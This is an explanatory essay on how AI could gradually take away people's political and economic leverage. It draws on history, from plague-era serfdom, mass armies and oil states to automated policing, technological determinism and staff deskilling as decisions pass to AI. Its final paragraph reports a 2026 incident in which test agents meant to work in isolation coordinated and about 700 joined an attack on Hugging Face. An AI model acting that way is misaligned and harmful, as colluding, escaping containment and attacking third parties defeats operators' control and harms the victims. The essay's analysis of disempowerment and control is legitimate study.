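Stateless people have no country that accepts them as citizens. About a million Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, for example, live in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars most of them from formal work. The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that slaves still had a place in a human community because others wanted their labour, whereas nobody wanted even to oppress the stateless. That supports Duvenaud's idea of a limit. But stateless people lack citizenship as well as an economic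 role, and many were farmers or shopkeepers before their governments turned on them, so their powerlessness may come from the law and not from being unneeded.

### What turns need into power

The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* proposes a rule that fits most of the cases in the table. A group has power if it can coordinate and can hurt the state, either by violence or by stopping work. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were scattered and illiterate, so they could seldom act together. Soviet workers could read and had telephones, but the state listened in, which made it hard for them to coordinate.

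The rule leaves out the ruler's side of the calculation. A ruler who faces a demand can put up with the disruption, suppress it or give in, and will tend to choose the option with the smallest loss. In the invented figures below, giving in always means a loss of 20.

| Who makes the demand | Put up with it | Suppress it | Give in | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockers on strike | 60 | 40 | 20 | Give in |
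| Slaves on a plantation | 60 | 5 | 20 | Suppress |
| Podcasters on strike | 1 | 40 | 20 | Put up with it |
| Unemployed crowd, human police | 30 | 40 | 20 | Give in |
| Unemployed crowd, automated police | 30 | 5 | 20 | Suppress |

Being needed raises only the first number. The dockers and the slaves do equally important work, but overseers and patrols make the slaves easy to suppress. The unemployed crowd does no work, but it can block roads and burn warehouses, so it gets its way as long as the police are expensive or unreliable. The table omits votes and rulers who give in because they think the demand is just.

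The podcaster example comes from *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, which uses it to answer the hope that people will keep jobs in which customers want a human being. Such jobs might pay well but give workers no leverage over the state. This seems to imply that countries should already have become less free as their workers moved from factories into services, but they have not. The essay answers that services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikers in the other 20% can still paralyse the country, and everyone else benefits from their leverage. Its author dislikes this answer because it is hard to test. Until machines replace the last lorry drivers and dockers, the world would look the same whether or not leverage matters.

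### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The Black Death offers one test of whether being needed gives people power. Between 1347 and 1352, it killed about 40% of Europe's population (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019, *Pandemics, Places, and Populations*). The land was still there, so each surviving peasant was worth more to a landlord. Economists can treat the plague almost as an experiment because it did not strike in response to wages or laws.

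The result in western Europe was what Kulveit and colleagues would predict. The same three economists report in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022) that wages rose and that serfdom, which had bound peasants to a lord and his land, died out in the west. Landlords resisted, and in 1351 the English Parliament passed a law to hold wages at pre-plague levels, but many employers broke it because they were competing for scarce workers.

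In eastern Europe the opposite happened: lords responded to the shortage by restricting peasants' right to move away, then took more of their land and demanded more unpaid work, as Macmillan's *The Return of Serfdom in the East* describes. By the seventeenth century, most peasants in the region could no longer own land independently.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a scarcity of workers caused the new serfdom. When workers are scarce and free, they are expensive, so landowners gain a lot by taking away their freedom. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts the historian Robert Brenner's objection that the plague had killed a similar share of people in the west, where coercion declined. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky later showed how both could be right. Scarcity makes workers' output more valuable, which gives lords more reason to hold on to them, but it also improves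 the offers workers could get elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. The second effect may be stronger if peasants can reach a town that will take them in, and the first may be stronger if the lords of a region agree to return runaways.

Politics helped decide which it was. Peters (2023), in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*, used data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth centuries and found that serfdom took hold where rulers had few sources of money other than the nobility. She argues that serfdom was against rulers' interests, and that nobles got it because rulers needed their help to pay for wars. On this account, being needed did bring power in the east, but to the nobles rather than the peasants, because nobles could withhold their money and peasants could not withhold their work.

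Obsolescence can sometimes make people freer, because a lord who needs workers has a reason to force them to stay, and one who doesn't may let them go. In the American South, cotton planters depended on Black workers for decades after slavery, and southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie have argued that planters resisted federal welfare programmes because they wanted dependent workers, and that this resistance weakened once machines picked the cotton. The civil rights movement won the Voting Rights Act in 1965, when machines were taking over the last of the harvest and planters had less need of Black workers.

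### Soldiers, taxes and votes

Governments also need people to serve in their armies. Duvenaud relays the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its population in the eighteenth century. Armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights backed by badly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some training and schooling. The Prussian elite disliked educating the population but had to compete with its neighbours.

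Prussians got schools in this way, but they did not get an elected parliament until the middle of the nineteenth century, and even then the votes of the rich counted far more than those of the poor. Schools are also not always a sign that a state values its people's skills. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite on this point, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after rebellions to teach obedience, which suggests that they feared the population as much as they needed it.

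In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested the effect of mass armies on taxes, using the top rate of inheritance tax in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. The two found that rates rose strongly when countries mobilised large armies. They found little sign of a rise after poor men gained the vote, which would be expected if votes were what mattered. Income taxes followed a similar course. The top American rate went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and Scheve and Stasavage's earlier work on the First World War found much larger increases in countries that had mobilised than in those that had not.

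Wars are expensive, so governments would have raised taxes in any case. But Scheve and Stasavage argue that fairness, rather than the need for money, explains why they raised taxes on the rich so steeply. When a state forces poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profit from military contracts, people who want to tax wealth can say that the rich should make a sacrifice too. So the conscripts' influence came partly from being needed and partly from an argument that other citizens accepted.

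Governments also gave some of these people the vote, but not reliably. In 1918 Britain extended it to nearly all men over 21, servicemen from age 19, and women over 30 who met a property condition, which left out many of the young women who had made the shells. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the same war, but a 1919 reform gave the vote to only a small propertied minority of Indians.

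The mass army may have been temporary anyway. Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, studied the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, while accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Most rich democracies ended or suspended conscription and kept their elections. That is mild evidence that political rights can outlast the military need that helped produce them, although these states still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

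### States that live on oil

A government with enough oil also depends less on its citizens for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore point to "rentier states", which get their income from a resource instead of taxes, as the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil could keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduced pressure for representation. They could also pay for larger security forces. Finally, people in these states were less likely to move into the kinds of modern jobs associated elsewhere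 with demands for a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons may confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before anyone found oil there, so its present government is weak evidence of what oil did. Using much longer records, they found that individual countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results suggested the opposite.

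Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil industry and kept a large part of the profits. In Ross and Andersen's analysis, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies after governments nationalised the industry. This fits the theory, since oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. Oil seems to have helped existing dictators survive, but there is much less evidence that it brought down established democracies.

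Duvenaud's own examples also suggest that if AI income works like oil income, a country's institutions at the time the money arrives may matter a great deal. In Saudi Arabia, he says, relatives of the ruling family live comfortably on positions that involve little work but risk losing them if they cause trouble. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shares the proceeds and still holds elections.

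Oil states still employ human soldiers and police officers, so they have not tested the full argument. But in some of them, most of the people who do the work are not citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but they can't vote, and their employers can usually have them sent home. The economy could more easily do without the labour of citizens, who nevertheless receive secure jobs and generous benefits. Citizens owe these to the law and the ruling families, not to what they produce, and like the foreigners, they can't remove the government.

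### The riots of 1830

None of these cases involves people who lost their work to a machine and then changed national politics. English farm labourers came close. They had earned money in winter by threshing (beating the grain out of the harvested crop) until farmers bought machines to do it. From the late summer of 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, burned hayricks and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

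Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), used newspaper advertisements to find out where farmers had threshing machines, and showed that riots were more common where the machines had spread. Poor relations between farmers and labourers might have caused both, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil, which affected how worthwhile the machines were but should not have directly affected how angry labourers were. They still found a link between the machines and the riots. Labourers rioted less where they could find other work nearby, which matches the experience of displaced workers elsewhere.

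The riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was largely about whether to reform Parliament. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Reformers won a larger share of the seats in 1831 where there had been more riots nearby. Few labourers could vote, so the change must have come from people with property, who had seen the violence up close and apparently decided that reform was safer. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

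The labourers thus had influence without being able to strike effectively, but they gained little from it. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders, and most farm labourers didn't get it until 1884. The courts hanged nineteen rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Labourers were also only partly obsolete. Farmers still needed them to bring in the harvest, so they had some reason to make peace.

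Duvenaud expects future unemployed people to be politically active, and he thinks this would hurt them. If a person's only income is a payment from the state, the way to get more is to campaign for it. He imagines 30% or 40% of the population having time to protest every day, and governments restricting their freedom because the state could not otherwise function. Until now, he says, governments have had to let people move about freely so that they could go to work. He believes Canada would have kept its COVID lockdowns for longer if it had not needed people to run the economy.

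His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension in this, since the same people would have more time than ever to make trouble but less power than ever. Both can be true if protest is troublesome enough to provoke a crackdown but not strong enough to prevent one, which is the difference between the last two rows in the table of costs. The events of 1830 support both halves of Duvenaud's prediction only up to a point, because the government punished the rioters harshly but Parliament still gave way on reform. Today's pensioners also have free time and an income from the state, and no democracy treats them as a threat. A large unemployed population might be younger and angrier, but nothing in the record suggests that repression is the only likely response.

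### Could ownership and votes outlast usefulness?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson says he thinks Kulveit and colleagues overlook what people would still own. He accepts that human wages will disappear, but income from machines would go to their owners, who are human and could have AI systems invest for them. Even if some AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%, or competition between copies might leave the AIs with only enough to pay for their computing.

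He therefore expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He doesn't see why they would let themselves lose it, especially with honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about one-tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

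The two accounts differ little for most people. A nurse who owns no shares loses her influence in both, and they disagree only about whether a few hundred people or nobody will hold it instead. Davidson's objection is reassuring only if ownership is widespread. He suggests that the state could spread ownership by giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the interest. People would then have their own income without depending on politicians to renew it each year.

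In the discussion below Davidson's notes, critics reply that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does today. One answer is that wages limit the harm from losing property. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

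Duvenaud replies with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. But most of the new industrial wealth went to other people, and as far as he understands, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer while the country grew far richer. He thinks human owners of a machine economy could be left behind in the same way. He also mentions that in 2025 ordinary savers could not buy shares in several of the leading AI companies because these were still private.

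The example supports Davidson about as well as it supports Duvenaud. Aristocrats dominated British cabinets for most of the nineteenth century, long after factories had overtaken farms. Serious decline came only from the 1870s on, with cheap American grain, new taxes on inheritance and a wider franchise. Aristocrats kept their property for several generations after they had stopped being useful, and began to lose it as other groups gained power. Their families still own a good deal of English land. The groups that gained power were also human, shared the aristocrats' language and laws, and mostly let them keep their houses.

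Duvenaud adds that English kings once had real power and now have very little. A commenter on Davidson's notes objects that this decline was not gentle. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their powers with those precedents in mind. On that reading, the monarchy shows what threats can do and is little evidence of how usefulness fades.

Acemoglu and Robinson explain why elites granted the vote by pointing to the threat of revolt. A frightened government can promise higher wages or cheaper bread, but rioters know that it may break the promise once they have gone home. The vote is harder to take back, so it can satisfy a crowd that a promise would not. Voting rights have often lasted long after the unrest ended, but elites could expect more unrest if they revoked them, and officials, soldiers and workers might have sided with the voters. After general obsolescence,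 the right to vote would have to survive with less of that support, or none.

### When machines do the policing

How much support would remain depends on who carries out the state's orders. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or gain independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people join them. Soldiers and police officers are more likely to have friends or relatives in a large, varied crowd, and to hesitate to act against it.

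On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The state had assembled thousands of police and soldiers, and many marchers expected them to shoot. The police and soldiers held their fire, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. East Germany needed its workers, but the outcome that evening depended on its need for police.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two protections that would weaken if machines replaced soldiers. A government can't badly mistreat the families its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Duvenaud adds a third protection, against coups. Today, someone who declares himself president on the radio has to persuade many officers, and anybody can call a soldier to ask whether the claim is true. If a few people held the administrator passwords for a robot army, they wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

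Surveillance would make suppression even easier. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes a scenario in which an AI analyst is assigned to every citizen, so the state could stop a protest before anyone had agreed on a time. People might also use AI to organise, but Duvenaud doubts that governments would let the public have systems that would help plan an effective revolt.

Protesters also depend on tools. In early 2022, Canadian lorry drivers who opposed a vaccine rule used their lorries to occupy the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks. Duvenaud points out that future protesters won't have such vehicles if they drive themselves and belong to a company. A few determined people could still attack an automated economy's weak points, such as power lines and data centres. But sabotage by a few people doesn't amount to collective agency, because it can stop things from working without giving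 a population any orderly way to say what it wants. It also gives the owners a reason to post more guards.

People's political power therefore depends heavily on whether machines take over most work or the security forces first. If machines took over most work while people still staffed the police and the army, the unemployed would be in roughly the position of the labourers of 1830, who had little labour to withhold but could still frighten a government into reform. If machines took over the security forces first, workers could still strike, but forcing them back to work would be much easier, as it was with serfs. Only when both had happened would people depend entirely on laws that nobody else had a practical need to respect.

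No country can yet use military force without people's cooperation. Today's military drones need people to build, supply and usually direct them, and those people can refuse. Designers could also build automated forces to reject unlawful orders, or require several separate institutions to approve their use. Such rules would prevent some of the abuses that soldiers now prevent by refusing orders on grounds of conscience. But whoever could change the software could remove the rules, so a legislature that wanted to rely on them would need to secure control of the software while it still had people to enforce its decisions.

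## Did people ever steer history, and what changes when machines decide?

A legislature can secure control of such software only if legislatures can direct technology at all. Some writers doubt that anyone has ever directed it. They think competition, technology and culture have shaped history regardless of what people wanted, and will continue to. On this view, people never had the control that some now fear losing to machines.

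Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022) compares humanity to small children on an amusement park ride, turning an ornamental steering wheel while the car follows its track. The blog's explanation is that anything that gives a short-term advantage over competitors spreads, because those who refuse it are outcompeted. If one shipping company burns a cheaper and dirtier fuel, for instance, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, even if every owner would prefer clean air.

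### From Ellul to Mechanize

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the argument its classic form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including machines, filing systems and propaganda. Once engineers can measure which of two methods works better, he argued, there is nothing left to choose, just as nobody chooses whether four is more than three.

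The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, took Ellul seriously but was less fatalistic. He thought people had accepted the disruption technology caused because it had become too familiar to notice, so few asked whether there were alternatives. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their aims to suit their means. For example, a university that can easily count publications may start to judge professors by how much they publish. If people lose control through habits like these, they could regain some of it by paying attention to them.

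The economist Robin Hanson sees culture as the main force in history. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that humanity's great advantage is natural selection working on behaviour that people copy from each other. Groups with useful habits grew and others imitated them, often without anyone knowing why the habits worked. *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, another post on the blog, compares this process to a sports car and genetic evolution to a tricycle, because cultural evolution is faster but breaks down more often. Hanson thinks that selection, rather than any person, steers cultural change, and he fears that it no longer works well.

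In essays from the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a process in which markets pay for better machines, which in turn enlarge markets. He treated people as material the process uses for a time. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he added that the process keeps speeding up while deliberation takes as long as ever, so there is less and less time to decide anything.

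Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, now uses this argument to explain its business and recruit software engineers. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. It argues that AI that replaces workers completely will be more competitive than AI that assists them, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and his colleagues therefore think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others. They also expect it to bring medical cures and abundance.

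### Strong and weak determinism

Critics often dismiss all such views as "technological determinism". The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that this label covers several claims, some much easier to defend than others. The claims differ on how far technology develops independently of what people want and how far it shapes society once it exists. Strong determinists think technology follows one path and society has to fit it, while weak determinists think technology has some momentum and influence, to a degree that depends on the circumstances.

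How much people seem to steer history depends partly on the scale at which we look. A historian of a single cotton mill will find owners and workers arguing over which machines to install, and the workers sometimes winning. Someone who compares continents over thousands of years will see farming, metal tools and writing appear again and again. People also have more room to choose where competition is weaker. Dafoe suggests that military and economic rivalry pushes societies onto similar paths, because those that ignore a useful weapon or machine may not survive.

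Barnett and his colleagues make a strong claim, though they call it a first approximation. Their best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two societies had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucrats and professional armies.

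These cases show that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but they show less about what people do with an invention. AT&T, for example, kept its telephone operators for decades after automatic switches existed. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* notes that household refrigerators could have burned gas, and that the influence of the electric power industry helps explain why most have electric motors instead.

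In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the Aztec example. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. He also objects that Barnett and his colleagues have made their claim impossible to refute, because they can call late adoption of a technology a delay and say that a technology never adopted didn't offer a decisive advantage.

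The complaint is fair as far as human cloning goes. Barnett and his colleagues admit that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence against their view. They don't say how many generations would be enough.

Barnett and his colleagues propose a better test, nuclear weapons. They argue that countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but that nothing can replace a nuclear bomb, so countries built bombs despite efforts to stop them. Nine countries now have them. But dozens of others could have built them and did not, South Africa dismantled the ones it had, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Nobody managed to prevent the technology, but treaties, alliances and pressure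 strongly affected how many countries have it.

Whether a technology has a substitute can also change. Drago's example is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments had subsidised it for years. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century failed, and so did American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s, which Barnett and his colleagues also cite. Those governments tried to keep a useful technology from people who wanted it, whereas subsidies for solar panels gave people an alternative to fossil fuels.

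Drago, who also co-founded an AI company, accuses Mechanize of inconsistency. He asks why it needs to recruit anyone if full automation is inevitable. That objection is weak, because people can hasten something that would have happened anyway. But if people can change how fast automation happens, or whether it replaces clerks before soldiers, they already control something important. A delay of thirty years would give a country time to hold several elections and set up a new tax system.

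Believing that a technology is inevitable can reduce people's control over it. Dotson (2015) treats this belief as an obstacle to governing technology democratically, since citizens who think a machine is unavoidable have little reason to demand a say in it.

### What it would mean to be in control

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, raised a more basic difficulty in an online exchange with David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors on the gradual disempowerment paper. Manheim wrote that people can lose control only if they have it now, and that nobody had defined control. The extreme definition would be that anything humanity unanimously chose would happen, but even a much weaker condition fails today. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre, they might not get their way, because the law protects the company. Critics could reasonably say that disempowerment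 is not new, and that AI adds to it mainly by concentrating wealth and power.

Krueger disagreed about the last couple of years. He also thought the trend was older than that if you count other technologies that process information about people and help turn money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. Still, he said he was closer to those who see gradual disempowerment as the continuation of a trend. He thought Duvenaud would put more stress on the change that comes when people are redundant. Manheim answered that the trend went back a couple of decades at most, unless you count all technology, and Krueger roughly agreed.

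Another participant objected that large majorities can do this kind of thing. If enough American voters cared about the data centre, Congress would probably pass a law. When a majority fails, the participant added, it is usually because other people have more power, which is different from humanity losing power. One reply was that most people have lost control either way, and that power concentrated in a few hands could pass to AI quickly.

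A useful test of control is whether the outcome would change if most people wanted something different for several years. Control also depends on whether people can undo a decision that turns out badly. The data centre shows only that a majority can't get its way at once. That is a poor test of control, because voters may want courts that protect companies from a sudden majority, since the same courts protect everyone else.

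| Development | Would it have gone differently if most people had wanted it to? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Farming replaces foraging | No | No, once populations had grown |
| The United States bans alcohol in 1920 | Yes | Yes, it repealed the ban in 1933 |
| Factories make chemicals that destroy ozone | Yes | Yes, though the ozone layer takes decades to recover |
| Burning fossil fuels warms the climate | Partly, and slowly | Emissions can fall, but much of the warming would last for centuries |

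Farming is the main historical example in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and the best case for the claim that nobody steers history. Farmers got more food from an acre than foragers did, so they had more children and tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers ate worse than foragers and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond has called agriculture humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. Farmers couldn't go back to foraging either, because a valley that fed a thousand of them could not have fed that many foragers.

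The ozone treaty, by contrast, is an equally clear case of people steering history. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, useful chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. Every country eventually joined, without a world government to force them, and production nearly stopped. The ozone layer is now recovering.

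Five years after Montreal, governments signed a convention on climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than in 1990. A determinist would be partly right to attribute the contrast to substitutes, because a few chemical companies could replace CFCs and nobody could replace coal and oil so easily. But politics also affected the search for substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, gave up most of its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty came closer.

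### More control, but for whom?

Since the historical record contains both successes and failures, control must be a matter of degree. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names three limits on it: people do not understand the long-run effects of their actions, many do not care much about them, and those who do care have trouble acting together. People can therefore plan a bridge or a vaccination campaign, but are much worse at deciding what international politics should look like in fifty years. Even successful attempts to shape the world, such as the framing of the US constitution, have had important consequences that nobody expected.

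All three limits could weaken. The essay suggests that AI could improve forecasts and help people negotiate, and so bring about what it calls the "Choice Transition", the point at which deliberate choice becomes the dominant force in history. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit makes a similar reply to Mechanize. He accepts that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent today, but says Barnett and his colleagues ignore the possibility that it could become one. If it did, past failures to steer history would be poor evidence about the future.

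Assadi is less confident. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Three things might prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a community could ignore its rivals. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose world government has a 50% chance, and each of the others has a 50% chance if the ones before it fail to appear. The chance that none appears is then 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). To get that below 5%, each would need a chance of more than about 63%. Assadi wants to show how much someone has to believe to be sure that people will choose their future, and he doesn't propose figures of his own.

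He also thinks AGI could help, because machines that enforce rules and never change their goals could stop competition from wearing away a society's values. He would count this as humanity choosing its future if "some group of humans" chose the machines' goals, which is a weak condition. The forum essay's possible steerers range from a democratic world republic to an immortal dictator. Under a dictator, history would be under more human control than ever before, but nearly everyone would have less control over it than a voter has now. So humanity could gain control of history, in Assadi's sense, even as collective agency ended.

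### Forces that had to work through people

Even if most of this history is right, it doesn't follow that people have nothing to lose. Competition may have determined which ways of life survived, but until now it has depended on people, who needed food, could refuse orders and sometimes changed their minds.

*Are We Losing Control?* quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. He wrote that every boat is a copy of another. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two and nobody copies it, so the sea in effect designs the boats. The essay compares software engineers to the source of mutations in such a process. They introduce changes, but their tools and the culture around them shape the result more than their plans do.

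Alain's boats also had to suit people well enough to keep them alive, because a boat that caught twice as many fish but regularly drowned its crew would soon have had no crew. The same was true of farming, which made people less healthy but spread only because it fed more of them. If boats could build and sail themselves, a design could spread however badly it suited fishermen. And if software writes the next version of itself, engineers lose even the small role the essay attributes to them.

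People have also intervened on purpose. In the early 1790s several hundred thousand Britons stopped buying sugar grown by slaves, and in 1807 Parliament ended the British slave trade while it was still profitable. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and the company decided not to renew it. Drago thinks AI researchers have this kind of power now because good ones are scarce. He reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta and reportedly accepted only after the company offered another $500 million.

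Businesses have more freedom than a strict theory of competition allows. The forum essay points out that a company can pay its staff well or refuse a nasty contract and still survive, partly because its rivals can't expand immediately and partly because their owners and employees have consciences too. Firms run by AI might not be held back by either.

Human involvement has sometimes been a useful safeguard, but not a reliable one. The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three centuries, and most people who worked in it did as their employers told them. But in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. His judgment mattered because the decision had to pass through him, even though he had no control over the arms race.

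### How people hand over a decision

People can give up such a position even if no machine disobeys them. Suppose a benefits office has 50 officers who together decide 10,000 claims a year and get one in ten wrong. The office buys an AI system that gets only one in a hundred wrong, and tells the officers to check its decisions.

If officers and the system make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 1,080 claims a year. The system will be right in 990 of these and the officer in 90, so an officer who insists on her own view when they disagree will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A lazy officer and a conscientious one who has looked at the figures will both approve whatever the system decides. The office now relies on the system and makes fewer mistakes than before.

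Next, the officers get out of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to look for growths in the bowel. When these doctors later worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. If the same thing happened in the benefits office, and the officers' error rate rose from one in ten to one in five, the system would be right in about 25 of every 26 disagreements, which would give the officers even more reason to defer to it.

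Eventually the staff can't check the system at all. They still approve each decision, but new recruits have never decided a claim themselves and don't know what a wrong decision looks like. Something similar can happen with much simpler software. From 1999 the British Post Office used a computer system called Horizon for its branch accounts, and prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for money that Horizon showed as missing. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence that they didn't, and the managers could not see inside the system. A judge found in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious faults. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

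That took about twenty years, but it was possible because branches could have gone back to paper, and because journalists, lawyers and legislators could understand what had gone wrong. The benefits office may also lose the option of going back. Because each decision now takes so little work, the government starts adjusting everyone's payments weekly, and the office is soon making two million decisions a year. At 200 claims a year per officer, it would need 10,000 officers to do the work by hand. It has 50, and they are out of practice. Like the farmers in the valley, the office now depends on the new method because it has grown beyond what the old one could support.

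An organisation need not go through all of these stages. Regulators make airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, although autopilots do most of the flying. The benefits office could have a second team investigate its 1,080 disagreements, instead of asking which side to believe. That would uncover most of the system's mistakes, but it would cost money every year, and a private firm in the same position might have competitors that skipped such checks.

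This kind of dependence can be hard to tell from ordinary usefulness. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, a programmer who lets AI write all of her code has not necessarily lost any power that matters. The post suggests asking whether people can still predict what a system will do, and whether an artist can use it to produce the picture she had in mind or can only pick from what it offers. One could also send human reviewers decisions they should reject and count how many they approve. A commenter adds that this test would miss cases where reviewers spot the error but do nothing, because they fear legal liability or their organisation responds too slowly.

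### States and companies as earlier machines

People have delegated decisions for a long time, though mostly to organisations. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and companies are artificial agents that people built to act for them. A state can repay a debt after everyone who voted for the debt has died, and a company can do things that none of its employees would do alone. Runciman thinks that those who worry about handing control to AI should remember that people started handing it to states and companies centuries ago.

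This supports the view that disempowerment continues an old trend. A claimant arguing with a welfare department already faces rules that nobody in the building wrote and that the clerk can't change. Companies can be just as hard to control. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India for about a century. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion, but Indians still did not get control of the government.

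But these artificial agents consisted of people. Winner traces his interest in technology to a speech at Berkeley in December 1964, when the student Mario Savio told the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. The machine was the university, and the students could stop it because it could not operate without students and staff. Officials can leak documents, go slow or resign, and because every department has to train some people who understand its rules, a new government can find someone to explain them. An organisation that ran on AI would need none of these people. It might be more obedient than a human bureaucracy as long as somebody could tell it what to do and check the result, but nobody inside it could object, and nobody who left could tell outsiders how it worked.

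### Slow and sudden loss of control

This is different from an AI system escaping its operators' control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). OpenAI did not want this and moved to contain the agents once it found out.

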